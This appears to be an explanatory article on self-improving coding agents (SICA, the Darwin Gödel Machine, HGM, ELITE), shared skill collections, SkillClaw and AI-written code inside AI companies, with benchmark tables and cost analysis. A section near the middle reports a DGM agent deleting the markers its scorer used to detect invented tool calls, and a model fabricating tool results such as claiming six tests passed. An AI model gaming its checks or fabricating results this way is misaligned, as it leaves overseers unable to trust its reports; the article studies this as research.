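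The first version of SICA could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. SICA soon wrote tools that change selected lines, and in the ninth iteration it added one that finds where a project defines a function or variable. The 15 iterations cost about $7,000 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the work. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the agent's success rate rose from 17% to 51%, with a peak of 53% in iteration 14.

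Single scores are noisy with only 50 problems. Success was 44% in iteration 12, 27% in iteration 13 and 53% in iteration 14. Averages are steadier, and they rose from 24% over iterations 1 to 5 to 38% over the next five and 44% over the last five, so the agent was still improving, but more slowly.

Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early rise in score came from the agent working faster within the five-minute limit. That limit probably made the starting score understate the model's ability. They also found that early ideas shaped later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to produce more ideas of the same kind.

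SICA's added reasoning tools brought little improvement on difficult maths and science questions. Its starting scaffold averaged 76% on two such benchmarks, while o3-mini, the reasoning model inside it, scored 87% and 79% on its own. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the tools interrupted reasoning that the model already did well.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes on benchmarks instead. Unlike SICA, it can build on any working agent in its archive, including mediocre ones.

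In each iteration, DGM picks a parent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a problem the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes the change in its own code, and DGM tests the new agent on 10 problems. Every agent that can still edit code stays in the archive and is tested on another 50, and the most promising are tested on 200.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

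w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the agent's success rate and n is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent with 50% success and four such offspring has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One with 40% success and none has a weight of about 0.27, so DGM is nearly three times as likely to choose it.

After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DGM's success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%, about level with the best open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked. In a separate run that used o3-mini to solve Polyglot problems, the success rate rose from 14% to 38%. DGM's starting agent, like SICA's, could edit files only by overwriting them. One important change let it replace a specific piece of text, and returned an error if that text was missing or appeared more than once. Later versions made several attempts at a problem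 and used another model call to choose the best.

Some of these changes also worked in other settings. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each run with different models and on the other benchmark.

| Where the agent evolved | New test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
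| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent transferred well, even to Polyglot. But the Polyglot agent hardly helped the Claude models on its own benchmark, which suggests that many of its changes made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini. Changing the programming language mattered less. An agent that evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one that evolved on all of them.

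### Does a better agent make better improvements?

Rising scores alone don't show that the agents are getting better at making changes, because a search that makes 80 changes and keeps the good ones can find a better agent even if that ability never improves. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change, however good the agents in the archive had become. They also tested two versions with less freedom to choose a parent.

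| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Builds only on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent wrote all the changes, DGM still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Continued search with an agent that never got better at making changes therefore accounts for about 60% of the rise. The other 40% is consistent with the idea that improved agents make better improvements. DGM also gained about 10 fewer points on SWE-bench when it always built on its best agent, so the breadth of the search mattered about as much as which agent wrote the changes.

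In the full DGM, where improved agents could write the changes, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent wrote them. Over 80 attempts, that is about 41 usable agents instead of 26. An agent that can replace one line is presumably less likely to break its own code than one that must rewrite the whole file.

This is a modest form of compounding, because earlier improvements made later ones easier. But it could have been a one-time rise in the rate of progress. The share of working agents can't go above 100%, and the paper doesn't show that it kept rising during the run. Part of the process also stayed fixed, since the same o1 model proposed the changes throughout and no agent could alter the rules for choosing parents.

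DGM compares less favourably once cost is included. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the version with the fixed original agent cost about $10,000, so DGM gained 1.4 points per $1,000 and the fixed version gained 1.9. DGM's extra 11 points cost another $12,000, which is 0.9 points per $1,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that the additional cost is worthwhile because the fixed version stopped improving early. That may be right, but they ended the fixed version's run before it had cost as much as DGM's.

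The comparison also needs more repeated runs. Three DGM runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so variation between DGM runs alone is unlikely to explain the 10-point lead over the fixed version. The paper reports no repeated runs for the fixed version or for SWE-bench.

### Successors that change how the search works

DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that is good at ordinary coding problems will also be good at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) relies on it less. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), HGM uses a measure called clade-level metaproductivity, where a clade is an agent and all its descendants. HGM chooses which line to develop further based on the descendants' results, so it can favour an average agent whose descendants do well.

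*Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent change its own method of improvement. It combines a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that writes the next version into one editable program. DGM could improve its file editor but not the procedure that decided what to change next, whereas a hyperagent can rewrite both. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that hyperagents and an earlier system, Gödel Agent, improved performance in more than one field. As with DGM, higher task scores don't by themselves show that the rewritten procedure was better at finding improvements. To test this, researchers would need to give the old and new procedures the same agent to improve and the same budget.

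*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares DGM and HGM using the same starting scaffold and models. It also tests the team's own system, ELITE, which doesn't use benchmark scores to choose its changes. In each generation, ELITE proposes seven improvements and builds each one in a separate copy of the current agent. A model then reads the seven programs and combines the compatible changes into a single new agent. Scripts check that the new agent runs properly, but not whether it solves more problems.

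DGM and HGM selected agents by their results on 60 SWE-bench Pro problems. After the search, the researchers tested the final agents on the same 60 problems and on parts of SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot that no system had used. The last column shows the average of the gains on Verified and Polyglot.

| Model and system | Search cost | Gain on Pro | Points per $10 | Gain on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
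| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DGM | $45 | 26.7 | 5.9 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, HGM | $30 | 28.3 | 9.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE | $8 | 25.6 | 32.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, DGM | $125 | 16.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, HGM | $90 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE | $20 | 12.3 | 6.2 | 10.0 |

Averaged over three runs with DeepSeek, DGM and HGM improved greatly on the problems they used for selection and hardly at all on other problems. The Qwen results are less certain because DGM and HGM had only one run each. With DeepSeek, HGM beat DGM by about one problem on Pro, though HGM cost a third less.

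DGM and HGM may have fitted their agents to the 60 Pro problems, but this can't fully explain the gains on Pro. ELITE never used results from those problems and still gained 25.6 points on Pro with DeepSeek, far more than on the other benchmarks. The starting scaffold may have had faults that mattered especially on Pro. Even a version of ELITE that made a single change per generation rose from 60% to 81.7% on Pro, while its scores on the other two benchmarks stayed at the starting level of 64%.

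### Most of the rise came in one step

Ren and colleagues also tested each version from one DeepSeek run after the search had finished. The first accepted update, written by the original agent, raised success on the Pro problems from 60.0% to 81.7%, which was more than four-fifths of the run's total improvement. The next four updates added only 5 points, or three problems, with two setbacks.

Of the seven separate changes behind that first update, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3% when the original agent built each one alone, and the seventh scored 3.3%. So a single change was usually enough for most of the gain, and the agent could write it without improving first.

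Later agents didn't become more reliable at changing themselves, either. Two of the first six generations failed to produce an accepted update, compared with three of the last four. These numbers are small, and an agent that already solves more than 80% of the problems has less room to improve. Still, the later steps were neither easier nor larger, as they should have been if the improvements compounded.

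A run with a stronger model and a better starting point improved more gradually. ELITE began with mini-SWE-agent and Claude Opus 5.5 and made six accepted updates in ten rounds. Success on the 60 Pro problems rose from 71.7% to 83.3%. The first update added one solved problem, the next two added four between them, and the last three added two, so the gains did not accelerate in this run. The final agent also gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot. These results show that self-modification can still improve a simple, established scaffold that uses a current model.

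ELITE's results also depend on checking that its new agents run properly. Without these checks, average success on Pro was 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's, and success on the other two benchmarks fell by 13 and 19 points.

### Why benchmark gains can look too large

A search that tests many agents on the same problems tends to pick one that scored well partly by luck, or because it suits those problems unusually well. DGM's best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 exercises used to select it, but 30.7% of the full benchmark, which includes those 50. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was 24 points on the 50 exercises and 16.5 on the full benchmark.

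Ren and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they changed ELITE to keep whichever of the seven new agents did best on 30 Pro problems. Success on Pro was 91.7%, about 6 points above normal ELITE, but success on Polyglot was 7 points lower. They ran this version only once, so the exact differences aren't reliable.

A weak starting scaffold also leaves room for easy gains. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) collects results from several systems on all or part of SWE-bench Verified.

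| System | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 17.0% | 53.0% | 36.0 |
| DGM | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| HarnessFix | 45.3% | 57.3% | 12.0 |
| Live-SWE-agent | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 |

HarnessFix repairs a scaffold using records of failed attempts. Systems in the table with higher starting scores gained less. The models and problems differ, so we can't tell from the table how much more any one system could improve. But SICA and DGM began with agents that had to overwrite whole files, and many of their early gains came from adding editing tools that other coding agents already had.

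Some of DGM's gain also came from extra computation. Its best agents made several attempts at each problem and generally cost more to run than the starting agent, so the before-and-after scores compare agents with different running costs.

The base model also limits performance. Over 80 iterations with o3-mini, DGM raised its success rate on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, the original scaffold scored 32.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could rewrite their own training code, but that would mean AI developing new base models, which none of the systems here does.

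OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A bad test affects an agent both before and after it changes itself, so these faults don't cancel the gains. But they make small differences near the top of the scale hard to interpret, and part of a better scaffold's benefit might come from helping a model use answers it remembers.

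### When the agent changed the measurement

A self-modifying agent can also raise its score by interfering with the scoring. Zhang and colleagues found this when they used DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the context was very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

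To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold record a marker whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the model wrote the same marker in its own text, the scoring program counted it as an invented tool call. The agents could edit the code that recorded the markers, but were instructed not to change the markers.

One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two rounds of changes. It had removed from its records the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented tool calls, but the model could still invent them. Another agent scored 1.67 with genuine improvements, such as deleting a claimed result if the tool had not run. A search based on score alone would have ranked the first agent higher.

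The researchers hid the scoring functions from the agents in this experiment, and such cases were more common when the agents could see them. In the main SWE-bench experiment, the o1 model that proposed changes could see the hidden tests for the problem the agent had failed to solve. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code by hand and found no sign that the agents had stored answers to particular tests.

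## Skill collections in everyday use

The experiments described so far ran for hours or days on tasks that researchers had chosen. Since late 2025, people have shared skills on public websites, where anyone can see how many there are, who copied them and when someone last edited them. These records cover far more skills than any experiment, but they rarely show whether a skill improved an agent's work.

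AI companies' own use of AI-written code is another source of evidence.

### Two million skills

Anthropic introduced the SKILL.md package in October 2025 as an open specification, so any company's agent can use it. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the format has no central registry and no package manager (software that installs and updates components). People reuse a skill by copying its folder.

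The collections grew quickly. Li and colleagues, who built SkillsBench, found about 37,000 skills in a January 2026 snapshot and 2,014,000 in another a few months later. The larger figure combines 234,896 skills from GitHub, 1,773,213 from marketplaces and 5,891 from partners. They removed duplicates within each group but not between groups, so a skill listed both on GitHub and in a marketplace counts twice.

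Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, found that one marketplace grew from 2,179 skills to 40,285 in 20 days, or almost 16% a day. Nearly a quarter of the new listings appeared on a single day in January, when public interest in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, was surging. Public attention explains this burst much better than skills helping agents to write more skills. The number of skills also doesn't measure capability, so this growth doesn't show that capability compounded at the same rate.

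Many of the listings are also copies. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for altered copies by comparing each skill's description, instructions and code separately. In one case, someone took a security-testing skill with 26 blocks of code and replaced its text with links to 24 smaller files. The two main files had no code in common, but the copy still named the original author.

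| Study | Skills examined | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destefanis and colleagues | 3,797,117 files | Identical SKILL.md file | 50.5% are copies |
| Ling and colleagues | 40,285 listings | Same name | 46.3% share a name with another listing |
| Zhu and colleagues | 137,470 skills | Similar description, instructions or code | 66.8% match another skill |

After grouping the matches, Zhu and colleagues had 56,043 distinct skills. Removing only exact copies would have left more than 117,000. In a labelled test, about 95% of the matches their method reported were real, but half the pairs in that test were real matches. Real matches are much rarer among all possible pairs, so a larger share of the reported matches could be false in the full collection.

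### Who writes, maintains and uses them

Nobody knows how many public skills agents wrote. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found explicit signs of AI generation in 14.4% of 138,133 distinct skills. This is a minimum, because many AI-written files carry no such signs.

The label also gives little information about how a skill was made. Skills in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library for research agents, usually start as a language model's draft, which the maintainers review by hand and test where they can. In Voyager and AWM, by contrast, an agent saves procedures from its own work. Public files don't show how many skills were made by agents in this way.

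Most skills have faults, though the share depends on what researchers count as a fault. Zhang and colleagues found at least one defect in 91.8% of skills, and *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, 2026) found a breach of recommended practice in over 99%. Some faults are trivial, such as a heading that repeats the skill's name. Others make a skill harder to find. Just over half of the skills in Zhang and colleagues' collection don't explain when an agent should use them. In a simple search test, skills with sound descriptions came first 88.5% of the time, and those with faulty descriptions 82.6%.

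In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills and found that most received little maintenance, while a small group of complex skills tied to particular software projects changed often. They included only skills with more than three recorded changes, so skills in general probably receive even less maintenance. Most edits added or refined material, and few reorganised a skill. Merging and pruning, which kept some experimental libraries usable, are apparently less common when people maintain the files.

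Use is the hardest thing to observe. Marketplaces publish installation counts, but an installed skill may never run. Ling and colleagues found that installations follow a different pattern from listings. Web-search skills made up 1.4% of listings but averaged 1,268 installations each, while infrastructure skills made up 24% and averaged 114. In *@skills*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that, unless the user names a skill, an agent can choose reliably only when fewer than 100 are installed, so most published skills have little chance of use. They are promoting a rival way to deliver skills, and they inferred the limit from several kinds of evidence rather than measuring it directly, but it roughly fits the results of the *SkillCoach* tests described earlier.

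A skill that runs may still not help. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, in which skills produced limited gains on software projects and sometimes made results worse because their advice conflicted with the project. The size of a public collection is therefore an even poorer guide to capability than the size of one agent's library.

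### SkillClaw and learning from many users

Most public skills change only when a person edits them. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically revises a shared set of skills, using records of many people's work with their agents.

During the day, each agent works for its own user, and SkillClaw records every request, action, error message and answer. It then groups the records by skill. If the same skill worked for one user and failed for another, the comparison may show which instruction caused the failure. A model reads the successes and failures together and decides whether to edit the skill, write a new one or do nothing. At night, SkillClaw runs the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day, and a model judges which did better. If the model picks the new version, every user's agent gets it the next morning.

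Ma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight users over six days, so their results don't come from everyday use. All the agents ran on Qwen3-Max, and the tasks came from WildClawBench. The table gives scores for the four categories they report, with averages added in the last row.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
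| Search | 22.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Safety | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Average | 28.1% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 37.2% | 37.2% |

About two-thirds of the average gain came after the first night. The later gains are doubtful. Search improved on day 4 and safety on day 5, but SkillClaw had added no new skill in either category the night before. It had retested the existing skills, got a higher score and treated that as the new best. Scores also stayed identical to a hundredth of a point for days, which suggests that the table carries the best result forward, a rule that lets luck raise a score but not lower it.

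The safety skills had changed on each of the first three nights, so those edits may have helped before a test detected any improvement. But the benchmark has only 60 tasks, about ten in each of six categories, and the 8-point rise in safety amounts to less than one task. Excluding the two retests, all of the improvement followed the first night. SkillClaw kept proposing skills after that, including a larger system for creative work, but rejected most of them. The results look like a one-time gain, though six days are too few to establish a permanent limit.

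The first improvements were basic. The accepted skill for search was an instruction to check that an input file exists before reading it. In a separate test with three requests, one round of revision raised the score for saving a report from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked details such as where to save the file. The score for finding deadlines in text, which required more judgement, rose by only 6.9 points.

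SkillClaw is mainly meant to let one user's experience help another, but the daily scores don't isolate that effect because they compare a shared library with its own starting point. Researchers could test the effect of sharing by giving eight other agents the same tasks and revision process but separate libraries.

### How errors spread with shared skills

A shared skill can stay in use after the task it was written for, along with any mistakes it causes. Suppose a British company's agent writes `read_date`, which correctly reads 04/03/26 as 4 March, and the company publishes it. An American company then copies it for invoices that put the month first. The function returns the wrong month without an error message, and the agent that wrote it gets no report of the failure.

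Updates to a skill often fail to reach its copies. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) traced 2,462 skills that developers had copied from a public registry into their own projects. Developers never edited 53% of the copies, and 40% of these unedited copies missed a later change to the original. Among the copies that developers did edit, 689 had originals that also changed, and 429 of these didn't take in the original's changes. Overall, nearly four in five copies whose originals changed didn't take in the change. Some developers may have preferred their own version, but a copied error could easily survive a fix to the original.

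Malicious skills also spread when other people copy them. Jiang and colleagues describe ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace. The skills stole cryptocurrency wallets, passwords saved in browsers, and the keys programs use to access online services. Zhu and colleagues show how harmful code patterns might be traced across copies. They started with 938 skills containing security-relevant code, which wasn't necessarily harmful, and found 6,376 related skills, of which 2,676 contained the same pattern. About 95% of the matching pairs in their full collection had different authors, so checking one author's skills would miss most copies.

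SkillClaw's central library avoids outdated copies because every agent receives corrections the next morning. But a bad revision that passes the nightly check would reach every agent just as quickly, so verification matters more for a shared library than for a private one.

### AI-written software inside AI companies

Public collections and SkillClaw leave the base model unchanged, but code that agents write inside an AI company can help change it. If an agent writes a better program for filtering training data or running experiments, that program may help researchers train a stronger model, which can then write better programs. This could raise the limit that a fixed model places on systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

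*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its main software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. Anthropic produced both sets of figures itself, and used its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

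Neither percentage measures how much faster research has become. A thousand lines of routine tests add more merged code than a one-line fix that saves an experiment. Suppose a project takes people 100 days of work, and an AI does 26 days of that work without creating any new work for them. They then have 74 days of work left per project, so they can finish about 35% more projects in the same time. The gain would be smaller if they had to check the AI's work, or if they spent much of their time waiting for training runs to finish.

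A loop also has to overcome the growing difficulty of research. Let s be the factor by which research speeds up each time the AI's ability doubles, and let r be the factor by which the work needed for the next doubling increases. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × r/s

If s is 1.2 and r is 1.5, each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the second takes five and the third just over six. AI tools help in this example, but not enough to keep the pace from falling. With s at 1.5 and r at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the first three take 4, 3.2 and about 2.6 months. If that pattern never changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months, so r would have to rise or s fall at some point.

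In the growth rule given earlier, r/s corresponds to 2^(1 − b). Compounding requires only that b be above 0, but doublings get shorter only if b is above 1. Anthropic's percentages give neither r nor s, so they can't show whether b is above 1 for its research.

### METR's task horizons

Progress across successive models is easier to measure than the loop itself. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's horizon, which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model spends working.

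In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours. The horizon doubled about every 89 days from 2024 onward, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019.

These numbers are less exact than they look. In March 2026, METR corrected its method and lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%, which equals only about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. The larger problem is that METR's tasks are now too easy. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The measurements therefore don't show whether the trend has since sped up or slowed down.

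Faster doubling would fit a loop in which AI helps build better AI. A simpler possible explanation is that AI companies have spent much more on chips and researchers since 2024, which could shorten the doubling time even if AI-written software contributed nothing.

### Separating the tools from everything else

Suppose a team at an AI company completes 60% of a set of tasks this year, compared with 40% last year. It has a better base model and a better set of tools, some of which the agent wrote and some of which engineers wrote or repaired. To find out what the tools contributed, the team would have to test the old and new parts in every combination. The results might look like this:

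| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 42% |
| New model | 50% | 60% |

The new tools add 2 points with the old model and 10 with the new one. Neither figure is the tools' true share of the 20-point gain, because the tools are more useful with the new model. The benefit also depended on the model in real tests of Live-SWE-agent, where making tools helped strong models but badly hurt GPT-5 Nano. Separating the effect of self-built tools from that of human work would require further tests that remove the agent's own tools but keep the engineers' tools.

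Everyday records usually contain only figures like the 40% and the 60%. Anthropic also released new models between February and August 2026, so the rise in research led by Claude could be due to better models, better scaffolds, more willingness to delegate, or tools Claude had built.
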